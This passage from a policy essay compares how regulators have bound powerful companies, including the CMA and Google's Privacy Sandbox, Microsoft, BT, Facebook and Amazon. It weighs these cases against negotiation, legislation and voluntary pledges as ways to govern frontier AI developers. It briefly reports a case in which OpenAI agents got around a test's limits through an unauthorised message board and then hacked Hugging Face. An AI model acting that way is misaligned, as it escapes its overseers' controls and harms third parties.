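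On 11 April 2025 the CMA asked Google about its plans. Google replied on 16 April that it had no plans to introduce the prompt or to make any material change to cookie settings in Chrome's normal browsing mode. It announced this on 22 April.

The talks had lasted nine months without producing new commitments on the prompt, which the CMA believed could harm competition. Google did not launch the prompt without them, but it may already have been losing interest in it. One advertising technology company later told the CMA it understood that Google had "rebuffed" an attempt to agree updated terms. The CMA neither confirmed nor denied this, and replied that the talks concerned the prompt, which was no longer going ahead. The published documents do not show which terms the CMA wanted or whether Google rejected them.

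### The release and the objections to it

On 7 May Google asked to be released from its commitments. On 13 June the CMA (2025) proposed to grant the request, published its summary of the tests and opened a consultation, which closed on 4 July.

On 10 October Google told the CMA that it would retire Topics, Protected Audience, Attribution Reporting and IP Protection (formerly Gnatcatcher). It announced this on 17 October, the day the CMA released Google from the commitments. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) lists ten tools that had reached general release. Google planned to keep only four of them, none of which chooses ads or measures their results.

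The CMA reasoned that all its concerns had depended on Google's plan to withdraw the cookies. Since the cookies were staying, rivals could still track users across websites and did not need Chrome's new tools to compete. Users would keep the controls they already had. The CMA therefore saw no material benefit that would justify the work of monitoring and complying with the commitments.

All fifteen respondents disagreed. Five said that Google could change its mind, and four pointed out that its public statements did not rule this out. One noted that Google was still telling developers on its website to prepare for restrictions on cookies. The CMA replied that this web page was out of date and that it was entitled to rely on Google's announcement and letters. Google had said in a letter of 7 May that it would not engage in "material signal reduction" in normal browsing, but reserved the right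 to respond to specific privacy and security problems or changes in the law.

The CMA also pointed out that it could fine Google for giving it false or misleading information. That power offers rivals limited protection, because a company can truthfully describe its plans in April and change them in December without misleading anyone.

Other respondents expected Google to act more gradually, perhaps by steering people towards Incognito, Chrome's more private browsing mode, or by extending Incognito's restrictions to normal browsing. The CMA replied that Google had said it had no such plans, and that Incognito accounted for less than 10% of Chrome page visits on Android and on Windows in the UK. One association called the CMA's reasoning circular, arguing that the new tools were too unimportant to distort competition only because the commitments had kept them in check. The CMA answered that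 they were unimportant because cookies were still available and worked better, which is convincing as long as cookies remain available.

Seven respondents wanted the CMA to keep the ban on self-preferencing in some form. The CMA said the ban had addressed a concern that no longer existed. One publisher suggested thresholds that would bring the commitments back, but the CMA said it had no legal means of setting them. If Google revived its plan to remove the cookies, the CMA might have to open a new case or use its newer powers over digital companies. Some respondents doubted that the CMA would act in time. The original case had taken thirteen months to produce commitments, although Google had not removed the cookies in the meantime.

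Two respondents also complained that they had lost money because of Google's changes of direction, and a third said that taking part in the CMA's process had sometimes been very expensive. The third respondent also warned that people would see the release as giving in to Google, with consequences for future investigations. The CMA thanked companies for their involvement and defended its decision on the basis of the legal test.

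Google had made no lasting promise to keep cookies, as the respondents pointed out. But the CMA applied the test to present circumstances, and on that basis its finding that the concerns no longer arose is hard to fault. Its decision to release Google from all the commitments is more debatable, because the Act allowed the CMA to keep them. Two respondents had proposed lighter supervision with less reporting. A duty only to give 60 days' notice before restricting cookies would have burdened Google very little if it had no such plans, and would have given rivals some warning. The CMA would have needed Google's consent to narrow the commitments in this way, and it chose not to seek a variation.

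### Did supervision make the difference?

According to the CMA, Google's original plans could have weakened competition without its oversight. The tests give this some support. If Google had removed the cookies in 2022, its replacement tools would have been even less mature, and publishers would probably have lost considerable revenue. The commitments did not require Google to keep the cookies. They were meant to make removal safe for competition, and the CMA expected removal to go ahead once Google had addressed its concerns. Google ultimately kept the cookies, which was better for its rivals than the terms the CMA had negotiated.

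For Chrome users, the same outcome can look like a lost privacy reform, because companies can still track them across websites unless users change their settings. Grib and colleagues checked 10,000 popular websites each week for six months and found that 75% still used ordinary, long-lasting third-party cookies. But it is not clear how much privacy the replacements would have provided. Earlier studies they review found that companies could combine Topics data over time to re-identify some users, and that Protected Audience could also leak information. If the CMA's involvement helped end the project, any lost privacy is a drawback of supervision, and the release decision contains no estimate of it.

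The project might also have failed without a regulator. Johnson told AdExchanger that he believed Google had begun in good faith, but that replacing cookies thoughtfully had proved incredibly difficult, if not impossible. Grib and colleagues found that only a few companies used most of the tools, and that use was already falling before Google announced the retirement. In Digiday's *'It's dead'*, publishers say they have little incentive left to support the project.

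However, low adoption is weak evidence that the tools would have failed anyway. Companies had little reason to pay for a substitute while cookies still worked, and each postponement gave them another reason to wait. The decline that Grib and colleagues measured also came after Google had dropped its plan to remove cookies for everyone. The tests are more informative because some of the browsers had no cookies. The tools recovered little revenue in the tests too, although low participation may have limited their performance.

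The CMA's effect on particular decisions, such as the reporting on the User-Agent string, is easier to establish. The CMA probably also affected the timing, through the required tests and the standstill.

There is much less evidence on why Google abandoned the plan. Google dropped universal removal about three weeks after the main testing period ended. It may have learned from the results that the CMA would object, or it may have seen for itself that its advertising business would lose money. The timing fits either explanation. By the time Google dropped the prompt, it was also fighting a US case over its search business that could have forced it to sell Chrome, which may have made a further dispute about the browser less attractive.

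Supervision probably made it harder for Google to remove cookies quickly, and the poor test results made removal less worthwhile. The published record cannot show whether either alone would have stopped Google, though the company's internal documents from the spring and summer of 2024 might.

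## Three views on binding AI developers by negotiation

The CMA supervised Google mainly to protect publishers and rival advertising companies from losing business. A government supervising frontier AI developers would be trying to prevent cyberattacks, biological attacks and the loss of human control over AI systems, where one mistake could do far more harm. Opinion on how to do this falls roughly into three camps. One would bargain with each developer and keep stronger powers in reserve. Another wants legislators to set duties and give a regulator the power to stop a model. The third would rely on companies' own pledges, outside assessors and existing law.

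Some people support parts of more than one approach. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made voluntary promises on the company's behalf while campaigning for a law that would also bind its rivals.

### Bargain first and keep powers in reserve

*Improving the way Apple and Google deliver app store services*, a CMA blog post from February 2026, defends negotiation by a regulator. It explains why the CMA proposed to accept non-statutory commitments from the two companies. The CMA had already designated both as having strategic market status, so it could have pursued binding conduct requirements instead.

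One reason was speed. A company is unlikely to fight terms it proposed, so the CMA expected "swift and uncontested market improvements". It gave the public three weeks to comment and planned for the terms to take effect seven weeks after publishing them.

The CMA also wanted to build on what the companies already did. Apple and Google had procedures for treating app developers fairly, but many app developers did not trust the companies to follow them. The CMA therefore asked mainly for openness and regular figures instead of designing a new system itself. A similar argument could be made for AI. AI developers know far more than any government about how they trained a model and which safeguards are practical, so a regulator could start from their existing safety policies.

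Finally, the CMA argued that it could change course. It said it would move quickly towards binding rules if the companies broke their commitments, or if the commitments did not work even when kept. A company that failed to comply would also be unlikely to get the same lenient treatment again.

The best-known theory of this approach is in Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which describes a regulator's powers as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the wide base with persuasion. If a company does not cooperate, the regulator moves up to warnings, then to civil and criminal penalties, and finally to suspending or revoking the company's licence. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that punishing first wastes the goodwill of companies that would have complied anyway, but that persuasion works much better when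 everybody knows about the severe penalties at the top.

Ayres and Braithwaite also defended "enforced self-regulation", which resembles a binding commitment. Each company writes rules to suit its own business, the regulator approves them or sends them back, and breaches of the approved rules are punishable. The company and the regulator can update these rules faster than a legislature can amend a statute. They recognised that a regulator might struggle to assess so many sets of rules, and that companies would try to write loopholes into them. With only a handful of frontier AI developers, the number of rulebooks would be manageable, but the loopholes would be harder to deal with because each company would understand its technology better than the regulator does.

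The CMA was writing about app stores and did not propose its method for AI. It also listed circumstances in which it would be unlikely to accept commitments:

- it and the company want very different things
- the company has little incentive to change
- compliance is difficult to observe
- the company could easily get around the terms
- its past conduct gives the CMA little confidence in it

Frontier AI seems a doubtful candidate for negotiated commitments by these standards. Competition gives developers a reason to cut back on slow or expensive safeguards, and outsiders can't easily see what happens inside a company before a launch. But several developers say they want more scrutiny, so their aims may be close to those of governments.

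There is some British evidence that cooperation can achieve things early. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has worked with developers since 2023 without statutory power over them. Waiting for a statute might have taken much longer. Amodei, who now wants legislation, illustrated how slowly political institutions move compared with AI in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He likened AI to the hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings*, who are trying to get help before an army cuts down the forest, and political institutions to Treebeard, a sentient tree who takes a whole day to greet another tree.

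AISI, however, has no powers in reserve, so it shows what companies will agree to when refusing carries no legal penalty. It is not a full test of bargaining by a regulator that has such powers.

### Set duties in law and create a power to stop a model

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of British MPs, considers AISI's work invaluable but does not think cooperation is enough. The committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before launch, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the government and the company disagree about a model's safety.

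The hardest case for supporters of negotiation is one in which AISI tests a model and concludes that it could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, but the developer believes its safeguards are adequate. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer decides whether to launch. The committee argues that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", with scientists and companies advising.

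This objection to private bargaining holds even when companies keep their word, because a developer could honour every term of an agreement that still allowed more risk than the public would accept. The CMA's procedure partly answers the objection, because the CMA has to consult people outside the negotiation. But it doesn't have to do what they ask. All fifteen respondents opposed releasing Google from its commitments, and the CMA went ahead. A statutory AI regulator might overrule the public too, though Parliament would at least have set the standard it applied.

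The committee identified ten gaps in British law. It wants definitions of unacceptable harm, a statutory right of access to models, and independent checks on companies' safety claims. It also found too little control over training and the use of models inside companies, no requirement to produce safety evidence before launch, no mandatory incident reporting, and nobody with adequate powers to restrict or halt a model. The remaining gaps concern compensation for victims, protection for whistleblowers, and the publication of model weights, which a developer cannot take back once people have copied them.

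The MPs do not expect one statute to do all this. They suggest that the UK may also need a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. Although they demand a power to stop models, they also want regulation to become more flexible, which brings them closer to the defenders of negotiation.

Recent incidents strengthened the demand for legislation. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, the chair of another House of Commons committee, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Onwurah cited a July case in which several OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to get around a test's limits and then hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In October, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees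 told the business committee that they had left over safety concerns. Its chair, Liam Byrne, said in the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that companies could not have "freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control".

The Hugging Face incident is good evidence for compulsory reporting and containment rules. It is weaker evidence for a power to block launches, since the agents caused the damage during a test. A regulator would need authority over what companies do internally, as the committee recognises.

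#### A developer's case for legislation

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom, and that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible US law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) gives the details.

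| Principle | What the law would require |
| --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | Developers assess a new frontier model when they start training it or begin using it internally. They disclose serious incidents and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators. |
| Testing | Government agencies, or organisations they license, test for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks. The government can block launches, training and internal use. |
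| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators get roughly the access of an employee to a company's safety practices and risk controls. |
| A speed limit | Developers may not let AI improve itself without human involvement. A waiting period is one possible method. |
| Pacing | The government moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry. |

Amodei wants a defined administrative process for blocking a model, so that officials cannot decide arbitrarily or in secret. He considers a pause in development neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes developers can build the technology safely. To keep China from catching up while American companies slow down, he would combine domestic regulation with export controls on chips, limits on Chinese access to data centres, and better protection against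 theft.

His main argument against relying on voluntary promises is that even if Anthropic and most of its rivals operated safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend. Its rivals are not obliged to wait, and one could use the two months to catch up. A law could impose the same delay on every developer it covers, whereas separately negotiated agreements would cover only the companies that signed them.

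Amodei used to put more emphasis on leading by example, and he still defends that approach. Anthropic's strategy was to adopt responsible practices and use competition for staff and customers to pressure other companies into copying them. He says this "race to the top" has worked, but that AI is now advancing so fast that companies also need to slow down.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied to the September essay that Amodei was right about commercial incentives but was the wrong person to set the pace. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. A leading company can gain from rules that preserve current positions, even if its chief executive is sincere. This is a reason for legislators to write the details themselves, but not to reject the whole package, since British MPs with no stake in Anthropic reached several of the same conclusions. However,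 none of Amodei's five headings covers compensation, whistleblowers or publishing model weights, which are all on the committee's list.

Supporters of legislation in the United States also disagree about who should legislate. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create a new expert agency. They argue that each time the government stretches a law written for another industry to cover a new technology, the next problem becomes harder to fix, as happens with software that engineers have patched too often. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that if Congress does not act, the states have a political opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens.

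#### Whether one country can do it

In December 2026 the UK business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that he did not think any one country could pass such a law. The business committee acknowledges part of the problem, which is that companies based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. In response, it seeks a global convention on AI safety alongside domestic law.

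Reynolds's objection is also a problem for anyone who would rather negotiate than legislate. If a developer would withdraw its models from Britain to avoid a law, it could threaten to do the same when a regulator tried to use its reserve powers. The regulator would then have little leverage in the negotiation.

The government has not settled on an approach. Narayan (2026) told Byrne in September that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave MPs four principles, which Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham wants humans to stay in control of AI, developers to be open about risks and report incidents rapidly, independent experts to verify how developers manage those risks, and everyone to aim for the public benefit. He called the principles the start of a conversation,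 and they would fit a statute, a set of negotiated commitments or an international code.

### Leave it to pledges, assessors and existing law

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, is a prominent opponent of new controls. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he puts the responsibility for safety on the companies and says of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic."

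According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks wants developers to face product liability instead of a system in which the government approves models. Product liability lets people harmed by a defective product sue for compensation, so a developer that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. The developer, which knows most about the model, chooses the precautions, and no official has to predict which models are dangerous.

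Sacks is also concerned that safety rules would protect the largest companies from competition. Which models a law covers often depends on how many calculations were used to train them. On 30 November he criticised a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He said the leading models use roughly 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, so the rules would also cover smaller developers.

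If testing and paperwork hypothetically cost $20 million per model, a company that spends $2 billion on training would pay 1% more, while a company that spends $20 million would pay twice as much as before. Sacks's criticism is strong against a low threshold, but legislators could answer much of it by raising it. The risk of a higher threshold is that a dangerous model might eventually fall below it as developers learn to get more from the same amount of computing.

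In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument against policies, including licensing, that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They argue that such policies concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few companies whose failure would affect everyone. They prefer resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents, whoever causes them, for example through better cyber defences. They do not share Sacks's trust in developers, and they see a role for government in building resilience. Someone worried about AI might still oppose a powerful licensing authority for the reasons they give.

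The US administration put part of this approach into practice on 29 September 2026. President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the White House was also considering whether to make the framework binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

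The administration has also involved itself in model launches. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes a government framework for AI models that officials had not published by mid-October. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. If Conner is right that the framework amounts to licensing, it combines the approval system Sacks opposes with the secrecy Amodei wants to avoid.

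#### How far existing law reaches

Some critics of the industry also support relying on existing law. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Zephyr Teachout argues that AI companies are trying to escape the laws that bind everyone else. They have asked for immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator that deals only with AI, and a federal law that overrides state laws. Teachout sees the special regulator as another way to escape existing law, while Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new agency because they think old laws are poorly suited to the industry. Teachout has no faith in pledges, so she agrees with Sacks on only part of the remedy.

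Narayan made a British version of the argument at the Labour Party conference. He said copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the UK, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer, John Buyers, who thought this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a claim from the copyright owner, but the law does not generally forbid training models. Copyright law also does little about models trained abroad. Getty Images sued Stability AI in England but dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence of training in the UK.

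Product liability has a similar gap. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that large AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. If a hospital or employer has to pay for a fault that only the developer could have prevented, the threat of a lawsuit gives the developer little reason to be careful. The committee also found British law "patchy and confused", with no single body coordinating the regulation of AI.

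Even well-designed liability works poorly for the worst outcomes, because a court cannot make a company pay more than it is worth. A developer that knows this has less reason to spend money on preventing a catastrophe that would cost more than its total value. Sacks's approach is therefore most convincing for frequent, limited harms that victims can trace to a particular product, such as a chatbot's harmful advice, while Amodei and the business committee worry most about rare and very large harms.

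### Where evidence could change the argument

Much of this dispute is about values, especially how much risk people should accept for faster progress and who should decide. But each camp also makes assumptions about how companies and regulators behave, some of which have been tested in other industries.

One view is that companies keep the legally binding terms they negotiate. If most do, and regulators punish those that don't, negotiation can provide much of what a statute would, and sooner. A record of breaches that drew little penalty would strengthen the case for duties set by law, although a regulator too timid to enforce a commitment might not enforce a statute either.

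Promises without legal force matter most to those who would rely on pledges, but they also matter to the CMA, which accepted such promises from Apple and Google on the understanding that it could impose rules later. If companies keep these promises only when a regulator can impose rules, the CMA's experience offers little support for an accord without a regulator.

The CMA could bargain with Google because Parliament had already banned abuse of a dominant position and made it punishable by fines. Bargaining over AI safety with powers in reserve also requires a law that creates those powers, so the first camp depends on the second achieving at least part of its programme. Existing laws might provide some leverage in the meantime.

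The camps agree most on monitoring. Amodei, Burnham and the signatories of the White House accord all support some form of outside checking, but they have not agreed on who should choose the assessors, what the assessors may publish, or who must act on a bad report. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what one evaluator had published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. Commitments and statutory duties will both be hard to enforce if companies can hide important information from assessors or their readers.

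Finally, any terms have to keep working despite changes in the technology and pressure from rivals. After two and a half years, Google's commitments no longer fitted its plans well, and its industry moves more slowly than AI. A negotiated agreement may be easier to revise than a statute, but only while the company still has a reason to negotiate.

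## Whether binding undertakings hold: Microsoft, BT and Facebook

Google's case is a poor test of whether powerful companies keep binding promises, because the most burdensome terms never took effect. Four older arrangements lasted long enough to be better tests. A US court supervised Microsoft from 2002 to 2011, and the European Commission held the company to a separate promise from 2009. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, oversaw binding undertakings from the telephone company BT for thirteen years. An undertaking is the British term for a formal promise to a regulator or court. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, has had Facebook under an order since 2012.

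### Microsoft in the United States

The US Department of Justice, 19 states and the District of Columbia sued Microsoft in 1998 for unlawfully protecting the monopoly of its Windows operating system. The case was about middleware, programs such as web browsers and media players that other software could run on. Popular middleware would have made the choice of operating system matter less. An appeals court upheld the core of the case in June 2001, so Microsoft, unlike Google, settled after losing. A federal judge entered the final judgment on 12 November 2002.

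Microsoft had to stop punishing computer makers that supported rival middleware, and had to let them and their customers remove access to Microsoft's own. It also had to license its communications protocols, the rules Windows computers follow to exchange information with servers, and document them well enough for other companies' engineers to build compatible server software.

The judgment created a technical committee of three software experts. The plaintiffs chose one, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid for the committee and its staff, gave them an office on its campus, and let them study its source code under a confidentiality agreement. The committee could also interview Microsoft employees and take complaints from other companies. But the plaintiffs could not use the committee's findings as evidence in court, and its members could not testify, so the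 plaintiffs would have needed other evidence to prove a breach.

Most of the trouble came from the documentation. The committee logged errors and worked with Microsoft for years to correct them. The Department of Justice (2011) and the other parties were still describing this work in a joint status report to the court on 22 April 2011, less than three weeks before the judgment expired. Microsoft had more than 400 staff working on the documentation, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft antitrust deal set to expire* (2011).

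Some terms ended in November 2007, after five years. Those on sharing technical information lasted until 12 May 2011, because Microsoft twice agreed to extend them. The Department of Justice's *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12* (2011) calls the committee "invaluable" and credits the judgment with helping to open the way for cloud computing and mobile devices. But the department was assessing its own work, and smartphones would surely have challenged Windows anyway. It is easier to accept the narrower claim that Microsoft stopped the conduct that led to the lawsuit.

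### Microsoft's browser choice screen in Europe

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, had a similar concern about Microsoft bundling its Internet Explorer browser with Windows. Microsoft offered to show European users a screen from which they could choose a rival browser. On 16 December 2009, the Commission made the promise binding for five years.

No independent trustee checked the browser choice screen. Mackie (2013) notes in *Microsoft Fined 561 Million Euros over Lack of Browser Choice* that Microsoft reported on its own compliance and at first did comply. It then released an update, Windows 7 Service Pack 1, without the screen. According to the European Commission's press release, *Antitrust* (2013), the failure lasted from May 2011 to July 2012, and 15 million users in the EU did not see the screen as a result.

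In December 2011, seven months into the lapse, Microsoft told the Commission in its yearly report that it was complying. Outside complaints, not Microsoft's own checks, seem to have revealed the problem in the summer of 2012. The Commission announced an investigation that July. Microsoft blamed a technical error and said it had since strengthened its software development procedures, according to a statement in MSPoweruser's *European Commission Imposes €561 Million Fine On Microsoft For Technical Error*.

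On 6 March 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million, about €37 for each user who had missed the screen. The law firm Hannes Snellman says it was the first fine for breaking a commitment of this kind. Another firm, Jones Day (2013), puts the fine at 1.02% of Microsoft's worldwide turnover, roughly a tenth of the legal maximum. The Commission considered the fourteen-month breach a significant part of the five-year term, but gave Microsoft credit for admitting the mistake and helping the investigation. The commitment expired in 2014 as planned.

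If Microsoft's explanation is right, the threat of a fine could not have deterred the breach, because nobody at the company had decided to commit it. A fine can still persuade a company to check its work more carefully. Here the check would have been simple, since anyone could have set up a computer with the new version of Windows and looked for the screen.

### BT and its network

Most British broadband companies reach their customers through wires that BT owns, and BT also sells broadband to the public. It could therefore harm its competitors by giving them slower repairs, worse products or less notice of changes than its own retail business received. In 2005 BT gave Ofcom undertakings to prevent this, and in return Ofcom did not refer the market to the Competition Commission, which could have ordered a break-up.

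BT put the local network into a new division, Openreach. For the main products, Openreach had to serve BT's retail business and its rivals on the same terms and through the same systems, a principle called equivalence of inputs. An Equality of Access Board inside BT, with a majority of independent members, monitored compliance and reported to Ofcom. If BT broke the undertakings, Ofcom could go to court for an order, and companies that suffered a loss could sue.

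The undertakings did a good deal for competition, and companies such as Sky and TalkTalk built large broadband businesses on BT's lines. But BT still controlled Openreach's budget and strategy, so it could choose investments that suited its own retail business even if Openreach treated every customer equally day to day. According to Ofcom's *Progress on delivering a more independent Openreach*, the regulator was concerned that rivals would invest less as a result, which could eventually affect prices and quality.

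Ofcom reached this view through a strategic review of the market that it began in 2015. The problem was more with the terms of BT's undertakings than with a breach of them. BT broke other rules in the same period, and in March 2017 Ofcom fined it £42 million because Openreach had wrongly reduced compensation to other providers for late business lines. Ofcom had imposed those rules on BT by regulation and could punish a breach directly.

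BT resisted making Openreach a separate company. In November 2016 it appointed a former director of Ofcom, Mike McTighe, to chair Openreach, but the next day Ofcom said BT must legally separate the business, according to Sharecast's *BT must legally separate Openreach, Ofcom rules*. Less than four months later, on 10 March 2017, BT agreed to make Openreach a distinct company within BT Group, with its own board, staff and strategy. Ofcom's *BT agrees to legal separation of Openreach* argues that this gives Openreach the greatest independence possible without the delay and disruption of selling it.

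Ofcom kept BT's old undertakings in force until the new arrangement was ready. It announced in July 2017 that it would release BT from them (Ofcom, 2017, *Statement on releasing the BT Undertakings*), but the release took effect only in October 2018, when 31,000 staff had moved to Openreach (Bicheno, 2018, *Ofcom officially releases BT from its Openreach undertakings*). BT's rivals had some protection throughout, whereas the CMA had no replacement for Google's commitments when it ended them.

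Ofcom called the 2017 commitments voluntary, so BT replaced undertakings that a court could enforce with promises that had a weaker legal basis. The new arrangement may still be harder to escape in practice, because people would notice if BT took back a company with its own directors and 31,000 employees, whereas it could quietly ignore a promise about how to set a budget. Ofcom also kept its power to regulate the network directly.

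### Facebook and the FTC

Facebook's order concerned deceiving consumers, not abusing a dominant position. The FTC alleged that Facebook had told people they could keep information private and then shared it more widely. Facebook settled without admitting that it had broken the law. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012), issued on 27 July 2012, had four main requirements:

- Facebook could not misrepresent how private or secure it kept users' information.
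- Before sharing information more widely than a user's privacy settings allowed, it had to explain this clearly and get the user's consent.
- Other companies had to lose access to information on its servers within 30 days of a user deleting it.
- It had to run a privacy programme that covered new and existing products.

An outside assessor had to review the programme after six months and then every two years for twenty years. Facebook chose the assessor, subject to the FTC's approval, and each review had to certify that the privacy controls were effective enough to give "reasonable assurance" of protection. Facebook had to send the first review to the FTC but kept the later ones, handing them over only if the FTC asked.

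The FTC later alleged that the violations started almost at once. An app that one person installed on Facebook could collect information about that person's friends. A notice on the main privacy settings page warned users about this, but Facebook removed it in December 2012, four months after the order became final. The sharing continued, even for people who had chosen the most restrictive setting on that page, unless they also found a separate page for apps. In April 2014 Facebook said it would stop giving developers friends' data, but according to the FTC (2019), it continued to do so for some apps until at least June 2018.

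Three of the assessor's reviews covered parts of this period. The last, by the accounting firm PwC, covered February 2015 to February 2017 and found the privacy controls effective. The FTC opened its investigation only in March 2018, more than five years after Facebook removed the notice. It did so after newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users through a quiz app.

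Facebook agreed in July 2019 to pay $5 billion, then by far the largest privacy penalty in the world and about 9% of its revenue for 2018. Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the settlement. The think tank New America also considered the penalty too small (Jackson, 2019, *FTC Announces Historic, Yet Insufficient, Settlement with Facebook for Privacy Violations*).

The settlement also replaced the 2012 order with a stricter one, which took effect in 2020 and runs for twenty years. The assessor must now gather and test evidence independently and may not rely mainly on what Facebook's managers say, and the FTC can remove the assessor. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must personally certify compliance every quarter and can face civil and criminal penalties for a false statement. If a breach exposes the data of 500 or more users, the company must report it to the FTC and the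 assessor within 30 days of discovering it.

#### A dispute over who can change the order

The new assessor found deficiencies in how Meta, formerly Facebook, was carrying out the settlement. In May 2023 the FTC cited the assessor's report when it proposed to tighten the order again. The changes would have barred Meta from using under-18s' data for advertising or to train its algorithms, and from launching new products until the assessor confirmed that its privacy programme had no important weaknesses. Meta called the proposal "a political stunt", according to the privacy association IAPP.

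Meta went to court, and the case depended on how the two sides had structured the 2019 settlement. The settlement included a short court order and an attachment containing the detailed terms. The FTC later issued the attachment as an order of its own. The FTC says it has the power to modify its orders, but Meta says the attachment is part of the court's order, so the FTC cannot change it alone.

The district judge decided that he had no jurisdiction over the FTC's proceedings, but the D.C. Circuit disagreed on 16 May 2025. In *United States v. Facebook, Inc* (2025), it held that the attachment was part of the court order and sent the case back, without deciding whether the FTC could tighten the terms. In April 2026 the government argued that Meta had settled knowing that the law allowed the FTC to modify its orders, as summarised in MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to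 stop reopening* (2026). Meta's lawyer was still disputing the FTC's authority at a hearing in November, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

The 2020 order remains in force, but Meta still does not have to follow the stricter terms the FTC proposed three and a half years ago. New Mexico obtained a much larger award under its own law in October 2026, when a judge there ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading the public about its privacy practices, including after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, as Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reports.

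### Amazon and Meta in the UK since 2023

The CMA accepted binding commitments from both Amazon and Meta on 3 November 2023. Both companies run online marketplaces and could use other businesses' data to compete with them.

Amazon promised not to use independent sellers' data to gain an unfair advantage over them. It also agreed to treat all offers equally when choosing which one to feature on a product page, and to let sellers negotiate their own rates with delivery companies for Prime orders. The CMA approved Alcis Advisers as monitoring trustee in February 2024, according to its *Investigation into Amazon's Marketplace*.

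Meta agreed to let competitors that advertised on its platforms opt out of having their advertising data used to improve Facebook Marketplace. The CMA's *Investigation into Meta's (formerly Facebook) use of data* records that these terms changed in August 2024. Meta can now exclude the relevant data of all advertisers, so that nobody has to opt out. The revised terms, in the CMA's *Annex 1B*, also require Meta to retrain any machine learning model behind Marketplace that has used the excluded data. The trustee, Grant Thornton, has a technical expert and now reports every six months. Most of the terms should last until 2029, unless the CMA imposes equivalent rules sooner under its newer powers over digital companies.

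By mid-2026 the CMA had announced no breach by Amazon or Meta and had released neither from its commitments. Its case pages for the two companies include no trustee reports, so outsiders have much less information than they had with Google. Like Google's, both sets of commitments are exempt from the 2025 fines. Amazon still faces a £2.7 billion UK class action over its alleged misuse of sellers' data, according to Law360's *Amazon Can Seek Seller Evidence In £2.7B Data Misuse Claim*.

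### What separates the cases

| Case | Binding force | Monitor | Breach or failure | Detection | Ending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, US, 2002 | Court order | Technical committee with staff and source code | Faulty documentation; no fine | Committee and other experts | Expired in 2011 after two extensions |
| Microsoft, EU, 2009 | Commission decision, backed by fines | Microsoft's own reports | Screen missing for 14 months; €561 million fine | Probably outside complaints | Expired in 2014 |
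| BT, 2005 | Undertakings enforceable in court | Board inside BT, reporting to Ofcom | BT kept control of Openreach's strategy | Ofcom's market review | Release in 2018, after legal separation |
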